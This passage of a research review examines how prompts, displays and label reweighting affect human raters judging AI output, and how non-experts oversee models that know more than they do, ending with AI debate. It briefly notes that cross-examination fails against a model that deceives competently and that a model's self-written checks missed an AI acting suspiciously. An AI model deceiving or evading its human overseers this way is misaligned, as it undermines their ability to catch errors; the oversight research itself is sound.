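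Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried through into the draft. In one task, the AI had to analyse user reviews of a note-taking app for its design team. Many reviewers complained that reminders disappeared and notes failed to sync, but one step in the plan was to emphasise the positives, so the draft described a "largely positive user experience". Another plan left out an essential step, and the third included irrelevant ones.

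After a first rating, people answered one of two sets of questions, both sets or neither:

- *Assumptions questions.* People picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. They could tick options or write their own.
- *What-if questions.* People chose the most critical step in the plan, then described in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed. They could answer "No impact".

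Both sets were compulsory, so they count as cognitive forcing. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. Ghosh and colleagues counted people as over-relying if they wrote feedback accepting work with a planted error, and as under-relying if they wrote feedback rejecting work without one.

People who answered the assumptions questions over-relied least, and those who answered the what-if questions over-relied most. The difference between them was significant (Cramér's V = 0.19). Because the two groups were nearly equal in size, this means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. No other difference in over-reliance was significant. The paper's summary calls the assumptions questions the most effective way to reduce over-reliance, but people who answered them didn't over-rely significantly less than people who were given no questions.

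The questions did not appear to make people more suspicious of sound work. Under-reliance was lowest with the assumptions questions and highest with no questions, although none of these differences was significant. If the pattern is real, the assumptions questions helped people tell sound work from flawed work. However, only two of the five pieces of work were free of planted errors, and one of those was a 45-word library notice meant as a warm-up.

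### Why the result is uncertain

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks, and its results run in the opposite order to those of their simple comparisons. The model is the better method, because the simple comparisons treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people.

| Questions asked | Rank by feedback accuracy in the simple comparison | Accuracy according to the model |
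|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (most accurate) | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| None | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 (least accurate) | 58% |

Taken literally, the model shows that the assumptions questions made people's feedback worse. But Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, so they may have counted wrong answers in the model instead of right ones. The model's results for the tasks support this explanation, because they show people being more accurate on the work with planted errors, while the simple comparison shows them being less accurate. If the figures are reversed, the assumptions group was right 67% of the time, and the group with no questions 48%.

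That would be an impressive gain, but its statistical significance is also unclear. The appendix gives two p-values for the difference between those two groups, 0.002 and 0.33. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not explain such a large gap. Until someone re-analyses the data, the experiment is reasonable evidence that the two sets of questions had different effects, but poor evidence that either set was better than no questions.

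Uneven dropout may also have affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have been about the same size, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group with the assumptions questions. If less careful people were more likely to give up on those questions, the people who stayed would have looked better even if the questions had no effect. But 59 people finished the version with both sets of questions, which suggests that the assumptions questions didn't drive many people away.

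### Why the what-if questions may have failed

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that imagining a different outcome and tracing its effects through a plan takes more effort than spotting an assumption. That may be part of the explanation, but people did not report significantly more mental effort with the what-if questions than with the assumptions questions.

The wording may have mattered more. People first had to name the most critical step and then imagine that it failed, which encourages them to think about why the step is valuable. In the plan for the app reviews, someone might have chosen the step about sorting reviews into themes and concluded, correctly, that the report would be a mess without it. But the error was in a different step. In the plan for the council minutes, the problem was a missing step, which nobody could choose.

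The counterfactual question in the van example works because it changes a fact about the case and keeps the AI's reasoning fixed. The what-if questions in this experiment changed the AI's reasoning instead. A question closer to the van example would have been, "If almost every review had been a complaint, would this plan have produced a different report?" A plan that tells the AI to emphasise the positives might have produced much the same report, and a reader who noticed this would have found the error. Ghosh and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against what-if questions that change the AI's reasoning, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

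The assumptions questions also gave people more specific help than the what-if questions did. The AI model GPT-4o wrote their answer options, including one wrong option for each step, so people could tick a plausible assumption without thinking of it themselves. The what-if questions used the same template for every task, and people had to write their own answers. Some of the difference between the two may therefore come from this extra help rather than from asking about assumptions.

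Interviews with 12 other people, who worked with each set of questions and with none, suggest how the questions might help. Five had first focused on the draft, and the questions sent people back to the plan. They often reread the source while answering, too. One person who hadn't known where to start checking looked at a single step and realised that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source. Any compulsory question that sent people back to the source might help. A comparison group that only had to reread the source before giving feedback would have tested this.

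People who answered both sets of questions were not significantly more or less accurate than any other group, so the experiment doesn't show that combining the questions helps or harms judgment. They also reported slightly more mental demand than people who answered only the questions about assumptions. A company considering a second compulsory question would need better evidence that it catches errors the first one misses.

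### Why the most helpful-seeming prompt may not help

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who answered both sets of questions rated them significantly more helpful for giving feedback than people who answered either set alone, even though their feedback was no more accurate. According to the paper's summary, people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions questions overall and four preferred the what-if questions.

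Raters have little basis for judging whether a prompt has worked, because nobody tells them which errors they missed. They can tell whether it gave them something to write. One person said in an interview that the what-if questions "put it in words for me". The questions helped this person express a doubt, but the person may already have had it. A prompt can also make people feel thorough when they have examined the wrong step in detail.

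Buçinca and colleagues found a different mismatch, between how much people liked a design and how much it helped them. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, but not significantly. People who enjoyed effortful thinking liked them significantly less, even though the designs clearly helped them when the AI was wrong. The paper compares this with research on teaching, in which students believed they had learned more from passive lessons but did better on tests after active ones.

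Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. Noticing the AI's errors could also lower trust, since a person who sees that the AI has overlooked a large pile of rice has a good reason to trust it less, whatever the design.

A company would be just as unwise to assume that an unpopular prompt works. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people disliked some of the extra effort that helped them, while in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the most demanding combination got the best ratings and brought no measurable gain. A company can use ratings to find out whether raters understand a question and will put up with it, but not whether it helps them judge.

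## Debiasing when raters choose between two AI responses

Raters who must choose between two responses can pick the one that sounds better even if it is less accurate, because judging how a response sounds takes much less effort than checking whether it is true.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested this by changing the tone of AI responses. The researchers gave several models tasks such as summarising a news article or describing a product, and added instructions that the raters couldn't see. These told the model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. One group of crowd workers rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 5, and a second group marked which kinds of error it contained. The researchers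 then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the crowd workers' error rates were than the researchers'. It leaves out responses in which the model refused the task.

| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors | Distortions of the user's material | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 5.3 | 7.9 | 2.95 |
| No instruction | 16.2 | 10.6 | 3.75 |
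| Assertive | 22.3 | 16.9 | 3.84 |

Crowd workers missed errors in responses of every tone, most of all assertive ones. Differences in how many errors the responses contained could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. Crowd workers reported more factual errors in hedged responses than in ordinary ones, even though the researchers found fewer, partly because hedged responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language didn't have the same effect as assertiveness. Crowd workers under-reported factual errors by 14.3 points in complex responses and 19.8 points in simple ones.

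The researchers, who had designed the experiment, acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. The models, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are also long out of date, so the sizes of these gaps are mainly of historical interest.

Other research suggests that some surface features sway raters and others don't. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people agreed equally often with a human's and an AI's comments on ableist language, but 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall and 23.4% preferred the human's. The researchers attribute this preference to style and structure. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), however, Bansal, Dang and Grover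 found no discernible difference in length between the responses that raters preferred and those they rejected.

### Three prompts for one pair of responses

Suppose a user asks whether adding salt makes a pan of water boil sooner. One response says, "Yes. Salt lowers the boiling point of water, so always add it first." The other says, "I don't think so. Salt should raise the boiling point slightly, though a spoonful probably makes no difference you'd notice." The hedged response is right, but a rater who remembers little chemistry is about to choose the confident one.

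A consider-the-opposite prompt could ask for one reason why the other response might be better. This draws the rater's attention to the response she was about to reject, and she may remember from school that dissolved salt raises the boiling point. She may also remember that salt melts ice on roads, and wrongly conclude that it lowers the boiling point as well as the freezing point. The prompt doesn't define "better", so she may instead write that the hedged response sounds more modest, which is a reason to prefer it but has nothing to do with salt.

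Raters who have already chosen the hedged response get the same prompt, and the merit they are most likely to see in the confident response is its clarity. If the prompt made 10% of raters switch regardless of their first choice, accuracy would move towards 50%. This would raise accuracy on pairs that most raters get wrong. But on pairs that 80% of raters get right, eight labels in a hundred would change from right to wrong and only two from wrong to right. To improve accuracy on those pairs, the prompt would have to make raters who chose wrongly switch at more than four times the rate of raters who chose correctly.

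An accountability prompt could state that a reviewer will ask the rater how she compared the two responses. She would then focus on what she can describe afterwards, and might look up the boiling point of salt water. But she could also tell the reviewer that the confident response answered the question directly, which is true and easy to defend, without ever checking its false claim. It would be harder for her to skip that check if the prompt stated that the reviewer will ask which claims she checked.

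A counterfactual prompt could be, "If the two responses swapped tones, which would you choose?" The rater then has to imagine a hesitant claim that salt lowers the boiling point next to a firm claim that salt raises it. If her choice changes, tone was deciding it. Of the three prompts, this one gives the most precise warning about confident wording, but it works only because the person who wrote it already suspected that tone was the problem. The rater still has to find out which claim is true, and if she can't, she may end up guessing.

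No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to any of these prompts and measured whether their preference labels became more accurate. Some related work, such as *Introducing the Cognitive-Biases-in-Crowdsourcing Checklist* (2021), is for the people who design labelling tasks. Raters don't see its 12 items on common biases. The effects of the three prompts on preference labels therefore have to be inferred from other changes to the task.

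### Changing what raters see, learn or answer

In the closest experiments, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*) asked people to compare two short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple grid game. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers taught everyone these point values, then tried to change the rule people used to turn them into preferences.

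Under one rule, called partial return, the preferred path is the one that collected more points. Under another, called regret, it is the one whose decisions came closer to the best available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. A third rule, change in expected return, counts both the points and how good the vehicle's final position is. It differs from regret only when the game involves chance.

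They tried three kinds of intervention:

- *Displayed information.* People saw each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without any instruction to use it.
- *Training.* People learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it. Some then made their choices in the same game, and others in a different one.
- *Question wording.* Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people answered a question such as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

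The table compares each group with people who had no such intervention. The last column shows whether a reward function learned from the group's choices, using the intended rule, produced near-perfect driving more often.

| Intervention | Intended rule | Did choices follow the rule more closely? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed information | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed information | Regret | Yes | Yes |
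| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Question wording | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question wording | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
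| Question wording, game with chance | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the information worked reliably, but a company could do this only if it already knew the correct rewards. Training also had strong effects in the same game, but training in regret no longer changed people's choices when they moved to a different game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired participants, though untrained people already followed the regret rule fairly closely. Changing the question was the easiest intervention and the least predictable. In the game with chance, a question meant to encourage the expected-return rule moved people significantly towards regret instead.

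Except in the experiment with displayed information, each group had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compared individual choices, and each person made dozens, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

Following a rule more closely is also different from being more accurate. Someone who prefers the lucky lottery winner and someone who prefers the person who saved their money can agree on every fact without either being mistaken, but an algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret one of their choices. The interventions were meant to make people's choices match the rule the algorithm assumes. Even a close match doesn't guarantee a useful result. The group trained in partial return made choices that followed the rule closely but produced a worse reward function, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a technical difficulty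 in working out rewards from choices of that kind.

Raters of chatbot responses often lack the facts as well. The rater in the salt example would know what to judge if she were asked "Which response makes fewer false claims?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" None of the three prompts makes that clear. She would still have to find out about boiling points. The experiments support trying a more specific question and checking that people interpret it as intended.

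### Written reasons and separate ratings

Some labelling projects ask raters to explain their choices. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 15 annotators compared pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, they chose the better response or marked both as good or both as bad, and explained their choice. A team leader checked their work and discussed it with them, so the design resembles an accountability prompt. But every annotator wrote explanations, so the project provides no evidence on whether writing them made the choices more accurate.

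Asking raters for an ordinary explanation of their choice may not help much. The question "Why did you choose this response?" prompts them for supporting reasons, and Koriat and colleagues found that giving such reasons did almost nothing for calibration. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who had already taken a position used their thinking to defend it. The evidence better supports asking raters for reasons against their choice, or for reasons before they choose.

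Explanations can still help whoever reads the labels. If two raters choose the same response, but one writes "clear and direct" and the other writes "salt lowers the boiling point", a reviewer can see that the first liked the tone and the second believed the false claim.

Raters can also score each response separately, so that a hedged response doesn't look weak beside a confident one. Separate scoring can change the preference label. Bansal and colleagues converted separate ratings on a seven-point scale into preferences, which matched people's direct choices in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. But most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and the two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of comparisons.

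Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, made a cleaner comparison by giving both tasks to the same 33 people. Across 720 pairs of responses, a person's ratings and direct choices favoured opposite responses about 12% of the time. Two raters gave exactly the same preference for 54% of pairs when they rated responses separately and 59% when they chose directly. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other, so disagreement seems to depend partly on the task and not just on the responses. Neither study had an answer key, so neither can show which format is more accurate.

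Some evidence on accuracy comes from AI evaluators. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), language models scored 36.05 when they chose between paired responses, some of which were designed to mislead them. Asking them to reason first raised the score to 40.12, but having them rate each response separately raised it to 52.35. If people behaved similarly, rating responses separately would help them more than reasoning first. That is very uncertain, though, because a language model and a person may be misled for different reasons.

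Separate ratings also produce more ties, which developers usually can't use to train a reward model on comparisons. Bansal and colleagues' human raters tied 40.8% of pairs when they rated responses separately and 30.9% when they compared them directly. The testing format also affected how much training seemed to improve a model. When people chose between responses directly, training on comparisons showed about twice the improvement of training on ratings (11.2 points against 5.3). When people rated responses separately, that advantage disappeared (4.3 against 5.0). A debiasing prompt tested in only one format could therefore look better than it is.

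### Giving biased labels less weight

Horter and colleagues leave the raters alone and change how much the reward model learns from each label. They replace the single fixed β of the standard preference formula, which represents raters' consistency, with a separate value for each label:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is another AI model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before the label loses much of its influence, and k sets how sharply the influence then falls. For example, if θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

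Suppose three raters choose a biased response and one chooses the correct response. With a fixed β, the reward model learns to score the biased response higher because more raters chose it. If the AI judge gives each biased choice a D of 0.8 and the correct one 0.2, the three biased labels have a combined weight of about 0.14 when training starts, compared with 0.95 for the correct label. The reward model then learns to score the correct response higher. Lowering β equally for every label wouldn't achieve this, because the labels' relative influence would stay the same.

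The researchers tested the method on simulated labels, without any human raters. They took questions that psychologists and AI researchers had designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, and paired a correct answer with a biased one. They marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the language model Mistral-7B.

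Before this training, Mistral-7B chose the correct answer to 42.4% of the test questions in the larger of two datasets. The table shows the results after training.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every correct one, ordinary training almost eliminated correct answers, while the adjusted method made them more common than before training. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a separate test of common misconceptions, hardly changed. The smaller dataset showed the same pattern, but its test set had only 21 questions.

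The benefit depended heavily on how well the AI judge could detect each bias. For 21 types of bias, the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and the method raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which the judge was close to guessing, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers used questions with known answers to choose θ and k. They also checked 20 examples of each bias to see whether the judge was consistently choosing the wrong answer. A company would need similar examples for the biases in its own data.

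Prompting relies on raters doing better when something directs their attention. Horter and colleagues' method instead relies on an AI recognising biased choices, and on enough raters choosing correctly for the reward model to learn from them. If every rater picks the confident response about salt, giving their labels less weight reduces the mistake's influence, but the reward model still has no label showing that the hedged response is better. A prompt could lead a rater to supply that label, provided the rater knows or looks up the boiling point.

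The AI judge has an advantage when raters can't check the facts. But if it can verify that salt raises the boiling point of water, it could label the pair itself, which leaves less reason to ask a person. A judge that can correct only for people's preference for confident responses might give less weight to every choice of a confident response, including the correct choices. It might also have the same bias as the raters, because it was trained on human preferences.

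Discounting labels is easier to undo than prompting raters. The original labels remain, so a developer who finds that the judge was wrong can retrain without the judge. When a prompt changes a rater's choice, the developer can't know what the original choice would have been unless it recorded the rater's choice before showing the prompt.

### When the bias is a real preference

Debiasing prompts could change preference labels that were not mistaken. Developers collect these labels partly to learn what people like, and some people like confident or brief responses. Someone who is cooking, for example, may want a short, firm answer. If a rater picks a two-sentence reply over a page of details and is then prompted to find reasons for choosing the longer reply, they will easily find some, since each extra detail can serve as one. The labels might then shift towards long replies, and the reward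 model would learn to favour them.

A response's confident tone can also be a useful clue to its quality. If the more confident response is better in 70% of pairs, a rater who always picks it will be right 70% of the time. Suppose she would be right only 60% of the time using her own knowledge. A prompt that makes her ignore tone and rely on that knowledge would remove the bias but make her labels less accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and its quality rating, and they point out that good responses may seem more assertive because they are good.

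In the study of ableist language, people agreed with the two sets of comments equally often, so preferring the better-organised set may have been sensible. A prompt that removed this preference would have led people to disregard the main difference between the sets.

Sometimes raters have no settled preference to protect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For instance, a neutral reply about whether Kanye is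 a good role model could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

These figures show only that scores were inconsistent, and the researchers had to judge why. But if people form many preferences on the spot, a consider-the-opposite prompt could change a label just by making them think of different things. The second label would be no more genuine than the first. With the reply to "Hello", people would have to look for reasons against an opinion they don't have.

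Stability over time is one sign of a genuine preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where raters had called one response "much better", because those choices were more consistent. If choices change this often without a debiasing prompt, an experiment that asks people to choose again after a prompt needs a control group that chooses again without one.

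A rater can be consistent without being accurate, though, for example by always favoring the more confidently worded response. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters from a dataset on harmful content reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters tended to see more harm. They say it is an open question whether the new verdicts are better for training.

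Telling raters the facts and asking again is a more direct way to separate a preference from a mistake. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) used a related design, in which people chose between ChatGPT responses, one of which had its true facts bolded and underlined. If the rater in the salt example switches once she knows that salt raises the boiling point, her first choice was based on a mistake. If she still chooses the confident response, she prefers its tone. The developer may decide not to train a model to satisfy that preference, but that is a decision about how the model should behave, not a correction of the rater's judgment.

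Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting an AI decide that people don't mean what they chose. They defend their method by limiting it to situations where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. Their test questions also had correct answers, but preference labels often mix a question that has a correct answer with one that doesn't, as in the salt example.

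A company could ask two separate questions, using a debiasing prompt when it asks which response makes fewer false claims and no prompt when it asks which one the rater would rather receive. It should probably put these questions to different people, because a rater's opinion of one quality can affect their rating of another. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers a response written for another request, the workers marked it down for factual errors as well as for being off topic, although its facts were no less accurate.

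## Debiasing when the AI knows more than the rater

Asking a rater which response makes fewer false claims works only if the rater can find out. Anyone can look up what salt does to boiling water, but it is much harder to check an AI that knows more law or medicine than the rater. Researchers have tried to help raters in this position by showing them AI-written arguments, evidence or questions. The results are only indirect evidence about debiasing prompts, but they show what kind of help makes a difference to someone who can't judge the answer alone.

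### Reading arguments for both answers

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which had 192 participants and used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, raters who read the model's arguments for both answers ended up 73% accurate, while those who didn't ended up 69% accurate. The arguments didn't significantly affect how much raters improved. Neither group beat the deference baseline of 75%, and the raters who hadn't read the arguments fell significantly below it.

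The arguments did make people more cautious about the model. By the end, people who had read them had raised their odds that its answer was right about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for people who had not. In an unplanned analysis, readers of the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on those it got right. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so if there really was no loss, the four-point gap in overall accuracy means that readers caught about 16 percentage points more of its errors. That would be a large benefit, but each person saw only one wrong answer, and a planned test found no evidence that the arguments made people follow the model more selectively.

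People who read the arguments also had significantly worse Brier scores, 0.376 against 0.329. Versions of this score differ in scale, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the individual figures. The two groups were about equally accurate, but people who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in a model that was usually right. The readers' extra doubt worsened their scores on three questions out of four.

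The instructions may explain some of that doubt. People in the arguments group read that at least one of the two arguments had to contain a problem, such as bad logic or an invented fact. They then saw the same model argue for both sides, which showed them that it could argue for something false. A one-sentence warning might have had much the same effect.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer when people asked it during the experiment. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions. The researchers had taught everyone to look for contradictions, for example by resetting the conversation and asking again. They warn that this would not work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent, or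 on one that deceives people competently.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People in that experiment could consult only the model. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain and let them search the internet. Each person checked a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they were not supposed to use AI. For each answer, half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help check it. For instance, when GPT-4 had to choose a Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, it first suggested looking up the exact meaning of "klaku".

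People with the research questions got 73% right and people without them got 74%. Again, neither group did better than GPT-4, which got 75%. Among the 67 people who took part first, the research questions lowered accuracy slightly but significantly, from 74% to 72%. This difference disappeared among the 39 who took part later. They had more freedom over how long to search, and the researchers offered them $15 for each right answer.

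Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People who had the research questions moved just as far towards wrong answers as everyone else, and less far towards right ones.

Many people said they grew more confident because they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote about a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another understood little of the legal material and went with the AI because it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's answer seemed to create a confirmation bias, leading people to treat support for any of its claims as support for its verdict.

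An unbiased person can also become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction for a fifth of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If the search finds no contradiction, confidence should rise slightly, from 75% to 79%. If it finds one, confidence should fall to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers would therefore fall from 75% to about 63%. In the experiment it rose, so people must have treated their research as stronger support than it was.

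That result doesn't show why they did so. They may have looked mainly for support, or they may have read the contradicting passage without recognising the contradiction. A layperson who finds the rule about posted withdrawals still has to see that it applies to the van.

The research questions were also a weak guide, as might be expected when the model writing them can't locate its own mistakes. For each of the twelve answers that GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged which of its six questions would help a non-expert find the mistake. At least one question was useful for every answer, but only 39% were useful overall, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

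Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the internet without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two got about 90% and 88% right, better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got only 50% and 58%. If a fifth of people could do so well alone, we would expect about twenty of the 106 to do so too. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved the scores of both strong and weak participants closer to GPT-4's own score of 75%. This is suggestive, but the group had only ten people, and the researchers hadn't assigned them to it at random.

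### A second look at an earlier success

These results were more discouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that people talking with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Their experiment used one set of questions on general and specialist knowledge and another on long stories. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

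Recchia and colleagues examined transcripts of those conversations and found instead that, on the knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the gap was larger, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This approach would be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody caught the model in a mistake, but the advantage would shrink as models came to know everything that people know.

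The number of messages is only indirect evidence, because harder questions probably lead to longer conversations. Cross-examination could help on hard questions and still be associated with wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't account for the results on the stories, where the number of messages made no difference. People couldn't read a whole story in the five minutes they had, so they had little knowledge of their own to rely on, yet people and the model together did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people and the model may have had different skills on that task.

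### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

Raters who lack knowledge might do better reading a source than judging an argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses that specially trained raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. Their fact-checking AI, built on the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

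The AI was right 87.7% of the time and ordinary online raters 75.1%. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its valid verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided these sentences and the AI decided the rest.

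They then tested which parts of the AI's work helped people with the difficult sentences. One group had no help, and nine others saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence levels, or two opposing fact-checks. Each group had about 72 people. The table shows three of the ten groups. For discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c), agreement with the AI's verdict counts as acceptance, whether or not raters could see the verdict.

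| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

(One of the paper's captions gives 69.3% for raters without help, but only 67.3% fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

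The display of search results and quotations improved discrimination with little change in the threshold. It was the only one of the nine displays to produce a significant overall gain (p = 0.023), but with nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts mostly made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

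The display closest to a consider-the-opposite prompt showed raters two fact-checks by the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Raters who saw both were 64.9% accurate, slightly but not significantly below those without help. They did no worse when the AI's own verdict was wrong and no better when it was right, and Jain and colleagues suggest that some people may have ignored the fact-checks. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

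Lack of motivation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Some raters could earn a bonus that doubled their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. With it, raters without AI help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but not significantly better overall. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed its mistakes despite the bonus.

### When practice made the help unnecessary

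Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Without help, these raters got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right, compared with 67.3% in the earlier round. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, got 70.0% right, significantly less than raters without help.

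Before the later round, the researchers collected more ratings with search results and quotations, and used majority votes to decide the difficult sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, two points above the figure for unaided raters. But those unaided ratings came from the first round, and some raters had practised since. In the later round, where everyone had similar experience, the two figures were 90.5% and 90.3%. Much of the earlier apparent benefit may therefore have come from practice.

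The harm done by the full display is more worrying for a company that wants experienced raters, because the better people get at a task, the more accuracy they can lose by copying an AI that is weaker than they are on the cases it sends them. The AI's verdict lowered people's accuracy even though the display also stated the AI's confidence, which was fairly well calibrated and low for all these sentences.

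### An alternative answer on the screen

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on subjects including specialist knowledge, long texts and signs of deception by AI systems. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, got 68.9% of the test questions right, while majority votes of three to five people got 49.9%. These figures exclude one set of questions that was too easy for the model.

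On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and could choose one or give another answer. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions, not by catching errors.

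Xu and colleagues found that people anchored on the first suggested answer and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. The second answer was therefore less useful than expected as an alternative for people who doubted the first. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut.

In another condition, the model broke each question into about nine smaller ones and passed the doubtful ones to people. This helped with some searches and long texts but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might have been acting suspiciously, the model wrote questions about gardening and none about the AI's behaviour. The research questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, since an AI again decided what people should check.

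Even ideal help with choosing between people's existing answers and the model's would have had limited effect, because the model was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. To gain more than that, people would have to find answers that most of them didn't already have.

### Debates with a human judge

Each side in these experiments had a single turn to argue. In a full debate, two AIs defend different answers over several rounds and attack each other's claims, and then a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this method of oversight in 2018. It depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones when an equally able opponent is looking for mistakes.

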